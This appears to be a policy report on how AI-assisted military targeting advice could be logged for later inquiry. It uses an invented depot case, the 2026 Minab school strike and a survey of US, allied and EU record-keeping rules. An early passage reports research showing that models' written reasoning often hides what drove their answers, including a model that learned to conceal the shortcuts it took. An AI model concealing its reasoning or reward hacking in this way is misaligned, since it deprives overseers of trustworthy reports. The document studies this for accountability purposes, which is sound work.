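Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In the depot case, a model might write that B and D share a date and an odd phrase, so they repeat the same report and the user needs a warning. This text appears to explain why the model answered as it did, and the log has no such explanation for what the planner and the commander did.

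A model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer. The model produces both the reasoning and the answer in the same way, through a vast number of calculations that the text does not describe. The written steps often influence the answer, because the model takes them as input when it continues. But other parts of the context can also influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning, and the reasoning can be a plausible argument for a conclusion that the model would have reached anyway.

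Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are old now, but a headquarters could easily use the same method, for example by adding a line to the standing instructions saying that the commander favours the northern route.

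Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but this does not mean it took fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An investigator who read such a model's reasoning and found no mention of shortcuts would be misled and could not tell from the log, because the cause lay in the supplier's training months earlier.

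Asking the model to explain its advice afterwards gives weaker evidence than the original log. If an investigator types "Why did you rank this depot first?", the model writes a new output that explains the old one. It can use the earlier text if someone supplies it, but it has no record of the calculations that produced that text.

If the investigator can still run the model, an experiment is a better way to find out what drove an answer than reading the model's written reasoning. The experiment doesn't require exact replay of the original run. To test whether report D put the depot at the top of a target list, the investigator could run the logged context 100 times with D and 100 times without it. If the depot comes first in 85 runs with D and 30 without, D mattered a great deal, regardless of the written reasoning.

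The model's stated reasoning can still be worth keeping as a source of leads and as evidence about the people who read it. If the planner read three confidently worded paragraphs of argument before accepting a ranking, those paragraphs may help explain why the planner trusted the ranking, even if they don't accurately describe how the model produced it.

### Reading a log after the outcome

An investigator who opens the depot log after a disaster already knows that the overlapping sources mattered, so the warning in entry 3 is easy to notice. For the planner at 09:21, it was one sentence among many, and most such warnings turn out not to matter.

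Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested its effect on judgements of blame. One group decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. A second group received essentially the same evidence, but also learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed. This group decided whether the city was negligent. In the first group, 24% thought the risk justified the precaution, while 57% of the second group found the city negligent for not taking it. A third group, warned about hindsight in a judge's instructions, did hardly any better.

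Experts, too, can judge the same decision more harshly when its outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, sent case files to 112 anaesthetists. The files came in two versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. The anaesthetists were judging written records in their own field, which is roughly what an investigating officer does with a log.

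A log can both reduce and increase hindsight bias. It keeps a fixed record of what was on the screen and when, so nobody can quietly add later knowledge to the account. But it also preserves every discarded caveat for a reader who already knows which one to look for. Suppose a headquarters produces 340 target summaries a day, to match the average pace of the 38-day campaign against Iran, and one in ten carries a warning about its sources. That is 34 warnings a day and almost 1,300 over the campaign. An inquiry into one bad strike will read only the warning about that target, whereas the staff had to deal with all of them.

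To judge whether a planner should have acted on a warning, it makes sense to compare it with similar warnings from other decisions. An inquiry could take 50 summaries with such warnings, add the one from the decision that went wrong, remove the outcomes, and ask experienced planners which warnings they would have acted on. If most of them pick the one from the failed decision, the planner probably should have acted on it. If they do no better than chance, the planner was unlucky, or the whole staff was overloaded. Investigators could rarely do this in the past because few units kept the working papers of decisions that turned out well. Logging preserves them automatically, which may be one of the better arguments for it.

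### Advice outside the system

Much military advice is spoken. At 09:50 the planner might have told the commander in person that two of the four reports were really one. The log would then wrongly suggest that the commander approved in ignorance, when the commander knew and accepted the risk. The commander might also have ordered the planner, in the corridor, to cut the estimate to a page, which would explain the deletion and shift some of the blame to the commander.

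Telephone records, door-badge data and diaries can show that two people were in contact between the deletion and the approval, but not what they said. To learn that, an investigator has to interview them. A log is most useful in interviews, where the investigator can show a witness a particular entry and ask about it. A headquarters could record and transcribe its briefings, but people would then hold some conversations elsewhere.

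The absence of a log entry is hard to interpret. If a policy requires all targeting advice to go through one system, and other records suggest that people followed the policy, the lack of a logged warning is fair evidence that nobody gave one. It is very weak evidence if staff routinely use telephones, separate chat rooms and their own devices, because someone could have given the warning there.

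### The school in Minab

The invented depot is an easy case because everything important happened inside one headquarters in 50 minutes. The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, is a much harder one. It happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign. According to Amnesty International, the provincial governor put the time at 10.45 am, an hour after the air strikes began. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, reported that 170 to 264 students were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

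Sources differ on how many people the Minab strike killed. A fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a toll of 168, most of them children, according to an Associated Press report published in The Korea Times as *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Just Security reported at least 165 dead, and Klare more than 170. Democracy Now!, citing an analysis by Sky News and the research group Forensic Architecture, reported that at least 121 schoolchildren and 26 teachers died.

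There is strong evidence that the missiles were American. Within two weeks, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data may have led to a mistaken strike. In September, the UN mission also found the United States responsible. President Trump suggested in March that Iran might have its own Tomahawk missiles. In June he said that "nobody" had intentionally attacked a girls' school, according to the Reuters report *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (Ynet, 2026).

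The Pentagon has not published its full inquiry. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying a CNN report, said that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike and that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold them until after the November midterms. The midterms were held on 3 November, and the Pentagon appears not to have released the findings by early December. Most public information about how the decision was made therefore comes from unnamed officials speaking to reporters.

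### The outdated record and the analyst's note

The building had once been part of a military site, and the American target record still described it that way. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, and the note never reached commanders.

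This kind of weakness was known, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office had pointed to long-standing deficiencies. The central database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

The information was public. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes what anyone could have found online. Satellite images also showed new walls and a separate entrance.

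There is a strong case that the United States had the information available, but the rest of the case against it is less clear. The word "ignored" in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* implies that warnings reached commanders, and by The Decoder's account the 2019 note did not. Some other warning may have reached them, but a filed note alone does not establish that anyone ignored it.

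### Maven's part in the strike

In October, Bloomberg published an account from people involved in the internal review, and EconoTimes summarises it. Military records still labelled the site as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility, and the Maven Smart System then recommended attacking it on the first day. Some personnel at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, which Bloomberg connected with staff cuts and decisions about their team's role. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a person made the final decision, but that was his assessment and not a finding.

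An earlier article, Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (March 2026), blamed people, citing former military officials and others familiar with the campaign. By their account, the compound was a deliberate target (one that planners choose in advance) and had probably been on a list that the United States had built up over decades. Analysts missed the changes in the images or failed to add the school to the database, and reviewers would then have checked the list again in the last day or two. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since it can compare old and new images and search public sources far faster than people can. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* similarly concluded that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding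 the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, citing The New York Times, doubted that the attack necessarily used Maven's Claude-powered functions.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Maven includes much more than its language model, so it could have recommended the school without Claude's involvement. And if the record was wrong before Maven processed it, people made the original error and the software passed it on. The accounts mainly disagree about whether Maven's recommendation affected the review. In Bloomberg's account, it made reviewers less careful than they would have been with an ordinary list, while in Albergotti's, reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target whether or not a machine had proposed it. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry and spoke seven months later, which counts in their favour. But they were anonymous,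 and people under review may prefer to blame software, just as people with a stake in the software may prefer to blame analysts.

### How the UN mission inferred recklessness

The UN mission went beyond the question of whether information was available. It found, in a report quoted by Ynet, that the United States directed the strikes "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". It also concluded that the failure to update the intelligence and check the building went beyond negligence, and that the school was the intended point of impact rather than the site of a stray missile strike.

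The mission reached this view without American records. According to The Korea Times, it interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, photographs, video and information from organisations and experts. The US government did not answer the mission's requests in June for information and meetings. The mission must therefore have based its finding about awareness largely on inference from outside evidence that the school was clearly identifiable, the means of checking existed, and nobody checked properly. The Asser Institute argues similarly that the failure was so apparent and its result so foreseeable that it is hard to believe the targeting staff did not at least accept the risk.

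It is legitimate to infer that someone noticed a danger from how obvious it was, and courts often have nothing better. But hindsight distorts that judgement, because the school now stands out in every image of the compound. Even if "the United States" was aware of the school, a particular officer may not have been. The analyst of 2019 may have known that the building was a school, and the person who approved the strike in 2026 may not have. A state can be responsible for failing to connect the two, but a prosecutor would need to show what one of them had in mind. Lawyers are still working through the public evidence. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026), published in November, is the first part of an analysis of whether the strike violated international humanitarian law.

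### What a full log would have added

Maven may well have recorded some of what follows, and the unpublished inquiry may already have used it. A full log, from the target record to the order to fire, would have settled several points that reporters and outside investigators still dispute.

A log with proper traceability would have shown how the outdated information reached Central Command. In March, military investigators did not yet fully understand how this had happened, according to The Nightly's *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a reprinted New York Times report. With such a log, an investigator should need hours rather than weeks to trace the approved target back to its database entry, the date the entry was last changed and the images it was based on.

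The log would also have shown whether Maven recommended the site, how high it ranked the site, what data it used, and whether a language model summarised anything. Everyone could have read the text of the recommendation, so the March and October accounts could have differed only on how people reacted to it. Anthropic's chief executive could have learned what role Claude had played, if someone had shown him the entry.

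Accounts also differ on the purpose of the attack. The UN mission said that the United States relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, while press accounts describe an old record of a military facility. These could both be true, but they imply different mistakes. A report of a commander's whereabouts is recent and soon out of date, so someone should have asked who supplied it, whereas a record of a facility can sit unchanged for years, so someone should have asked when anyone last checked it. The target nomination in a log would show which of these the planners gave as their reason.

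Two checks are also in doubt. American targeting doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, that tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. The Decoder says it remains unclear whether anyone started vetting this target, although one former senior official thought it unthinkable to skip the step on the first day of a campaign. Albergotti could not establish whether reviewers asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. A request leaves a log entry, so if the log's coverage is known, a missing entry would mean that nobody asked. If the log also recorded what was displayed to the reviewers, it would show whether they saw the date of the imagery, which The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says was seven years old.

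The reported overconfidence in Maven is harder to test, but a log would help. Investigators could compare how often reviewers rejected Maven's recommendations with how often they rejected targets from other sources, and how long they spent on each. A rejection rate near zero could mean that reviewers were overconfident in Maven or that nearly all of its recommendations were correct, so investigators would also need to check a sample of the targets independently. None of this would show what the reviewer of this particular target was thinking.

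### What a log would not have changed

A log confined to Maven would have missed the most important document in the case. The 2019 note was in a tool with no link to the target database, so on the published account Maven could not access it. A reader of such a log would conclude that no warning existed, even if the log was complete, accurate and intact. Investigators found the note because they looked elsewhere. At most, Maven's log could have listed the databases the system consulted, which would have let a reader identify the ones it did not.

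Logging would not have corrected the record either. The software would have stored a wrong classification, a recommendation based on it and an approval, each with an exact time. A warning on the screen that nobody had verified the site for seven years might have saved lives, but that is a check before the decision, and a headquarters can build either a check or a log without the other. The same is true of an automatic search of public maps, which some targeting experts now want. An auditor who reviewed old entries before the war might have warned about the problem, but the Government Accountability Office had already warned about the system as a whole in 2020, and the replacement was still late in 2026.

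Some of the causes would not appear in any targeting log. If Bloomberg is right about the civilian-harm specialists, the log would show only that no specialist opened the file, and the explanation would be in budget and staffing decisions made long before. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the project that became Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Someone investigating that shortage would start with personnel files.

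Commanders and politicians also chose the pace of the campaign before the first target appeared on a screen. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor, or about one every 86 seconds. That is not the time spent reviewing each target, because many people worked in parallel and had prepared much of the list in advance. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, said that the systems serve mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. A log could show how little time each reviewer had, but any record of the decision to give them so little would be in other documents.

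## What existing rules and proposals require to be traceable

A headquarters is unlikely to connect its chat tool, word processor and approval system into one log unless a rule or a contract makes it. American and allied governments have published many statements about traceable military AI since 2020, but few of them oblige anyone to keep a planner's prompt, the model's output and the edits in between. Several cover only weapons and leave out the advice that people act on before anyone fires one. (Archives law applies separately and has its own tests for what an office must keep.)

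### The "traceable" principle and the tribunal

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceable means that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

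The principles apply to combat and non-combat work, so they cover a chatbot that summarises intelligence. They are department policy because the secretary of defense issued them in a memorandum, but they set no retention period or penalty. The wording is also mostly about how developers make a system. A supplier could satisfy nearly all of that sentence by thoroughly documenting its training data and test results, yet keep no record of a planner cutting a warning at 09:21. Solomon's *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, a Stanford University policy memo, calls the principles a useful foundation but criticises the department for not turning them into enforceable requirements for logging and monitoring.

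The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018 and that closed in 2021, argued for a higher standard, under which a tribunal should be able to re-create events from audit trails. For the depot, a log of prompts and outputs would not meet that standard, however well the supplier had documented the model. The department never had to adopt the standard, because the commission could only make recommendations.

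### Directive 3000.09 and its rewrite

Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, binds the whole Defense Department. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The current version, from January 2023, also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase about human judgment has never had a clear definition.

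The directive covers weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It also covers some functions that pick out or rank targets for an operator, but only as parts of a weapon system. A language model that summarises four reports about a depot is not part of a weapon system, so the planner and the commander could comply fully with the directive without keeping any record of what the model told them.

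President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that requires the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The rewrite could extend the directive to decision-support tools, as some members of Congress want, or it could loosen it. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a policy making suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reads that order as a sign that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

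### What S. 4682 would add

The clearest American proposal to require records is S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced it on 4 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill would require a system to maintain records of "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions". These records would have to be good enough for reviewers to check, after an engagement, whether people had kept proper responsibility for the use of force.

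It is unclear whether this duty covers advice. It applies to any autonomous weapon or "artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, buys or operates, but the bill doesn't define "artificial intelligence capability". Read literally, the term includes GenAI.mil. However, the bill's official title mentions only autonomous weapon systems, the review happens "post-engagement", and the bill defines the use of force as kinetic force against a target. The department could therefore argue that the duty doesn't cover a chatbot summary. Opponents could answer that Congress would not have added "artificial intelligence capability" if it had meant only weapons.

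In the depot case, the four retrieved reports would count as target selection data if the headquarters went on to strike the depot. The approval is clearly a human action. So is the planner's deletion, but the bill uses the word "operator", and a planner editing an estimate in a word processor may not count as one. The bill's definition of human responsibility is a reason to cover the deletion, because it requires "informed human agency", and nobody can check whether the commander was informed without knowing what the planner removed.

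"Decision logic" is the hardest item to apply to a language model. If a program ranks targets by a fixed formula, an engineer can file the formula as its logic, but a language model has no equivalent. A contractor might offer the model's written reasoning instead, which would satisfy the bill's wording but is unreliable evidence. The full context, settings and model version would be more useful to an investigator.

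The whole duty also applies only "to the maximum extent practicable". A headquarters that has lost its network could rely on that wording to avoid logging, but so could a programme office that finds logging inconvenient. The bill sets no retention period for the records and no rules on who may read them.

The bill's other useful idea is a central repository for incidents and near misses, which the department would model on aviation safety reporting. It would take reports of unintended behaviour and of failures in how people and machines interact, including cases where a system picked a target the commander did not intend but nobody struck it. A deleted warning that an officer caught before the strike might also qualify. Most decisions that nearly go wrong never lead to an inquiry, so the repository could collect cases that a duty to keep records for review after an engagement would miss.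 It would still depend on someone noticing the problem and reporting it.

### The defence authorisation act

Kelly's bill was one of several bills that fed into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to Liang, the draft mostly followed a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and included large parts of Kelly's. The draft would have required the systems it covered to keep records of target selection data and logic. Liang's summary does not mention operator actions. If the draft did not cover them, it would be much less useful for the depot, where the crucial event was a person's action.

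The House committee's draft was less specific than the Senate's and left more to the Pentagon. It directed the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, this included systems for operational planning, developing targets, choosing munitions and recommending engagements. That plainly covers decision-support tools, and a summary that feeds a targeting estimate very probably influences such a decision. But the Pentagon could have satisfied the House draft with guidelines that included little about logs.

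Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that the House wording would be a "big change". He argued that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI reaches a decision. His argument supports covering advice as well as weapons. If software has replaced the people who checked a plan, a rule that applies only from weapon release misses much of the decision.

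The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before. In both chambers, most Democrats who opposed the bill did so because of the war in Iran, so the narrow House vote is weak evidence of how much support the AI provisions have.

The House Armed Services Committee released the final, 4,110-page version of the FY2027 NDAA on 8 December. Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Rules Committee planned to meet on it the next day, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded. The NDAA was therefore still a bill then, though Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year since 1961.

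The June drafts do not reliably show what that text requires. Title II of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) covers research, testing and evaluation and would be a natural place for the Senate's rules, but none of its section headings mentions target selection records or decision-support tools. The closest heading is for a pilot programme on automated data security for AI systems. The provisions could be in another title, or the negotiators may have dropped them, so it would be a mistake to cite either committee's wording as the law.

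### How far Pentagon projects follow the existing guidelines

A new statute would help only if programme offices acted on it, and their record with the 2020 principles is mixed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined that record in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The Pentagon calls its approach to applying the principles Responsible AI. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort and left much of it to the department's components, such as the military services and defense agencies.

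GAO asked ten components about one AI project each, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four components said none of their project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, the six priority areas it uses to apply the principles. Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs.

Ten selected cases cannot show how common the problem is across the 378 AI uses the department had reported by February 2026. The answers also came from the components themselves. Having a requirement that mentions Responsible AI doesn't establish how well a project keeps logs, since a project can keep excellent logs without such a requirement or ignore one it has. Still, an office that doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system's outputs seems unlikely to have planned carefully for an investigator who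 needs them two years later.

GAO found problems with collaboration and staffing at the Chief Digital and AI Office, which oversees Responsible AI for the whole department. It recommended that the office address its workforce needs and define roles and meeting frequency for the forum where components discuss Responsible AI. The office also lost standing in August 2025, when it moved from reporting to the deputy secretary of defense to reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering.

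The department's priorities have also changed. In its January 2026 strategy, it stresses speed and interprets Responsible AI to mean using models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military use. The strategy does not repeal the traceable principle, but a programme manager with a deadline can expect the leadership to ask about speed rather than traceability.

### NATO, Britain, Australia and the European Union

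Other governments have used similar language, with different legal force.

| Text | Wording on traceability or records | Does it bind? | Does it reach advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's Principles of Responsible Use (2021) | AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Politically, as a commitment by the allies | Yes |
| Britain's JSP 936 (2024), a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI | Carries out a principle that relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs | Yes, within the ministry | Yes |
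| Australia's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021) | Asks "How are the actions of AI recorded?" | No, it is a technical report | Yes |
| Article 12 of the EU's AI Act (2024) | High-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" | Yes, for civilian uses | Not if the use is exclusively military |

NATO lists traceability with explainability and says that review methods, sources and procedures should support both. A member state could claim to comply by testing a model thoroughly before buying it. JSP 936 has more force because it binds the ministry's own staff, including senior officers who are accountable for responsible AI in their part of the organisation. But its underlying principle concerns understanding, and the depot's planner and commander could both have fully understood the model. The problem arose because one of them removed a sentence without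 the other knowing.

The Australian question is the most direct of the four, but it does not cover the decisive event, because a planner made the deletion. The question also has no legal force. The Australian government has a policy on AI for its public agencies, but it exempts the defence portfolio.

Article 12 is the only one of the four that creates a legal duty to log. It applies to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the logs must record at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. These items closely resemble entries that the depot log needs. Companies and users generally have to keep the logs for at least six months.

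The EU AI Act does not apply to AI supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because the exclusion depends on use, the same product can be covered in a hospital but exempt in a military headquarters. Member states can write their own rules for their armed forces. Until they do, European law may require better records of how an employer's software rejected a job applicant than of how a model helped choose a target.

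### Solomon's decision log

Solomon proposes rules specifically for language models in military work. Before anyone acts on an output in strategic planning or a crisis, an officer of at least grade O-5 (a lieutenant colonel in the Army or a commander in the Navy) or a civilian of similar rank would have to approve it. The approval would go into a decision log with the prompt, the output and a brief justification.

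Models could not start, approve or carry out the use of force on their own, and could not independently nominate or rank targets. People could use outputs for these purposes only as decision support, and only after a designated official had approved them in writing. Material for propaganda, deception and other influence operations would have a separate log, which would also record the intended audience, the channel and the operation it belonged to. An operator and a review board would both have to clear the material.

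A new Military AI Oversight Committee within the department would keep a central, encrypted log of all military content that language models generate. Each output would carry a timestamp and the name of a human supervisor, and the committee would store it for at least five years. The committee could make surprise inspections, investigate incidents and order the removal of systems that broke the rules. The person who approved a recommendation would be legally and ethically responsible for the outcome.

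Suppose the depot falls under these rules because the headquarters is considering it as a target. The decision log holds the planner's prompt, the model's summary with its warning, and a line from the commander such as "Sources consistent, depot confirmed." It has no copies of the four reports and no record of the deletion or of when the commander opened the estimate. An investigator would find the warning next to the commander's approval and could easily conclude that the commander had read the warning before approving.

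But the result depends on what the commander has to approve. Under Solomon's wording, the officer approves the output before operational use. If the software makes the commander open the model's own text, the commander sees the warning even though the planner cut it from the estimate. That would be a check before the decision, and better than any log. Most headquarters would probably prefer to have the commander approve the estimate, but then the log attaches the approval to a text the commander never saw.

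Adding the approved text, the retrieved sources and the time of opening to Solomon's log would fix most of this.

The rank requirement adds little here. Battalion commanders are usually lieutenant colonels, so the depot's commander may well have had the necessary grade already, and seniority does not help anyone notice a sentence that is no longer there. The rule on responsibility fits the case badly as well. It would put the blame on the commander, who did not know about the overlap, and say nothing of the planner, who made the cut. A department can decide by regulation who answers for a decision administratively, but a criminal court would still ask what each of them knew. (Whether a compulsory justification improves review or only produces stock phrases is a separate matter.)

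The central log is the most valuable part of the proposal because the headquarters under investigation would not control the record. It need not be expensive. At GenAI.mil's rate of use and the storage prices assumed earlier, five years of exchanges would cost less than $1,400 a month to keep, or about $41,000 for three secure copies.

### Speed, cost and the wrong kind of rule

Solomon expects commanders in fast-moving operations to see logging and approval as friction, with some reason. If an officer needs three minutes to read an output, approve it and type a justification, the Iran campaign's average of 340 targets a day would take 17 hours of officers' time. The 1,000 targets of the first day would take 50 hours, whereas Palantir's chief technology officer says one person with AI can plan that many strikes in four hours.

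Reading and judging would take nearly all of those 50 hours. At 20 seconds each, typing justifications for 1,000 targets would take about five and a half hours, and automatic logging causes no noticeable delay. The complaint is therefore mostly about human review, and verifying the target is already a legal duty. Critics at a hearing in Washington were instead worried by the speed of AI targeting, as Oliverio (2026) reported in September in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. If they are right, a rule that slows approval to the pace at which people can check a target is working as it should.

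How much a delay matters depends on the target. A ship's crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile and cannot wait for a lieutenant colonel to write down a reason. Kelly's bill allows for this by stating that it does not prohibit autonomous systems that intercept incoming threats under human supervision. A mobile rocket launcher may leave within minutes. For such targets, a rule could let the officer approve the strike first and write the reason afterwards, ideally before the strike report arrives, because a reason written after a bad result is weaker evidence. Fixed targets such as buildings leave more time. By one account, the compound in Minab had been on a target list for decades, so taking three more minutes to approve the strike would not have mattered.

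Solomon proposes giving military leaders seats on the oversight committee to address commanders' reluctance. This may make them trust the committee more, but it won't speed up approvals. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight", but he doubts that officials would loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. A rule requiring senior approval because today's models make certain errors could easily outlast those errors. Requiring only a record would stay useful longer, since investigators will want to know what happened however good the models become.

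A mandate would also need engineers to connect old programs and auditors with security clearances to read the records. GAO found that such skilled staff are scarce. The Senate committee's draft would have given the Pentagon's operational testing office new testing duties while, according to Liang, the administration was proposing to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Without enough staff, a mandate would produce a large archive that nobody examines until something goes wrong. The archive would still be useful to an inquiry, but nobody would catch bad habits early.

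The objection about office software is stronger. GenAI.mil received about 380,000 prompts a day in its first five months, many of them surely about travel claims, slides and emails. If an officer had to spend one minute approving each answer, the department would need nearly 800 officers doing only that for eight hours a day. It would be absurd to put a tool that tidies memos through the senior weapons reviews and tests against enemy jamming that make sense for a missile. Solomon does not ask for senior approval of every output, but her central log covers all of them, and a broad reading of "artificial intelligence capability" in S. 4682 would apply the same design requirements to office software as to missiles.

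Exempting office products would not work either, because the same chatbot can edit a memo and summarise the intelligence on a depot. The House's wording is better on this point because it depends on whether a system is meant to influence decisions about force. But it still classifies systems by their intended use, and a general chatbot is intended for almost anything.

It makes more sense for the burden to depend on where the text goes. The chat tool would log every exchange automatically, with no effort from the user. When someone puts model text into a target file, an estimate or an order, the software would also require the sources, the edits and an approval tied to the exact version. The memo would never trigger those steps, but the depot summary would trigger them at 09:21, when the planner pasted it into the estimate. The original prompt and full output would already be in the log.

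## When a prompt or an output is an official record

Archives law may forbid a headquarters to delete its exchanges with a language model, even where no defence rule requires it to log them. In the United States, the Federal Records Act of 1950 requires each agency to keep records that adequately document its decisions and essential transactions. An agency may destroy a federal record only under a schedule, a list of record types and retention periods that the National Archives and Records Administration has approved. Staff may delete material that is not a record at any time, unless another law forbids it. Whether they may delete the planner's chat about the depot therefore depends mainly on whether it counts as a record.

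### The two-part test

Information must meet two conditions to be a federal record. First, an agency must have made or received it under federal law or in connection with public business. Second, the agency must have preserved it, or it must be appropriate for preservation, as evidence of what the agency did or for the information it contains. The planner typed the depot request on duty, so it easily meets the first condition. The second is harder to assess because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009) largely lets each agency judge what is worth keeping.

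The regulations are more definite about drafts and rough notes. An agency must keep a draft if its author circulated it to other employees for an official purpose, such as approval or comment, and it contains unique information that helps explain how the agency reached a decision. A draft that nobody else saw does not meet this test, even if it contains such information. Labelling a file "personal" does not change whether it is a record, and when staff cannot tell, they must treat it as one.

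### What the National Archives decided in August 2026

The National Archives applied the test to AI in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (memorandum AC 11.2026, 21 August 2026). Under the guidance, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record, but what people do with the material afterwards may. A prompt or an output is more likely to be a record if the agency relied on it in a decision, if someone circulated it, or if staff captured it in an agency system and used it for official business. Each agency is primarily responsible for applying these factors.

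In one of the Archives' examples, an employee asks an AI platform some early questions for a white paper, then changes her topic and never uses or shares the answers. The exchange is probably not a record, even though she had switched on a feature that saved it.

The exclusion of commercial programs such as Gemini and ChatGPT from federal records covers the software itself, which the agency did not write, but not what employees type into it or get back. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* described the exclusion more broadly, reporting that uses of these programs are probably not records. The difference matters for GenAI.mil, which gives its users those programs.

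The Archives also considered audit trails, meaning any saved history of queries and results. A log of everything an agency's staff do on an AI platform is not automatically a federal record. But if the agency's security office suspects an employee of misusing the platform and uses an extract of that employee's history in an investigation, the extract becomes a record. The depot log would therefore gain protection when an investigator used it in this way. Until then, an administrator could delete it to free disk space, unless particular prompts or outputs in it were already records for another reason.

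Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies which fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight. The rule on audit trails seems most open to this criticism, because investigators mainly need logs of decisions that looked routine at the time, and nobody will have captured those for an investigation.

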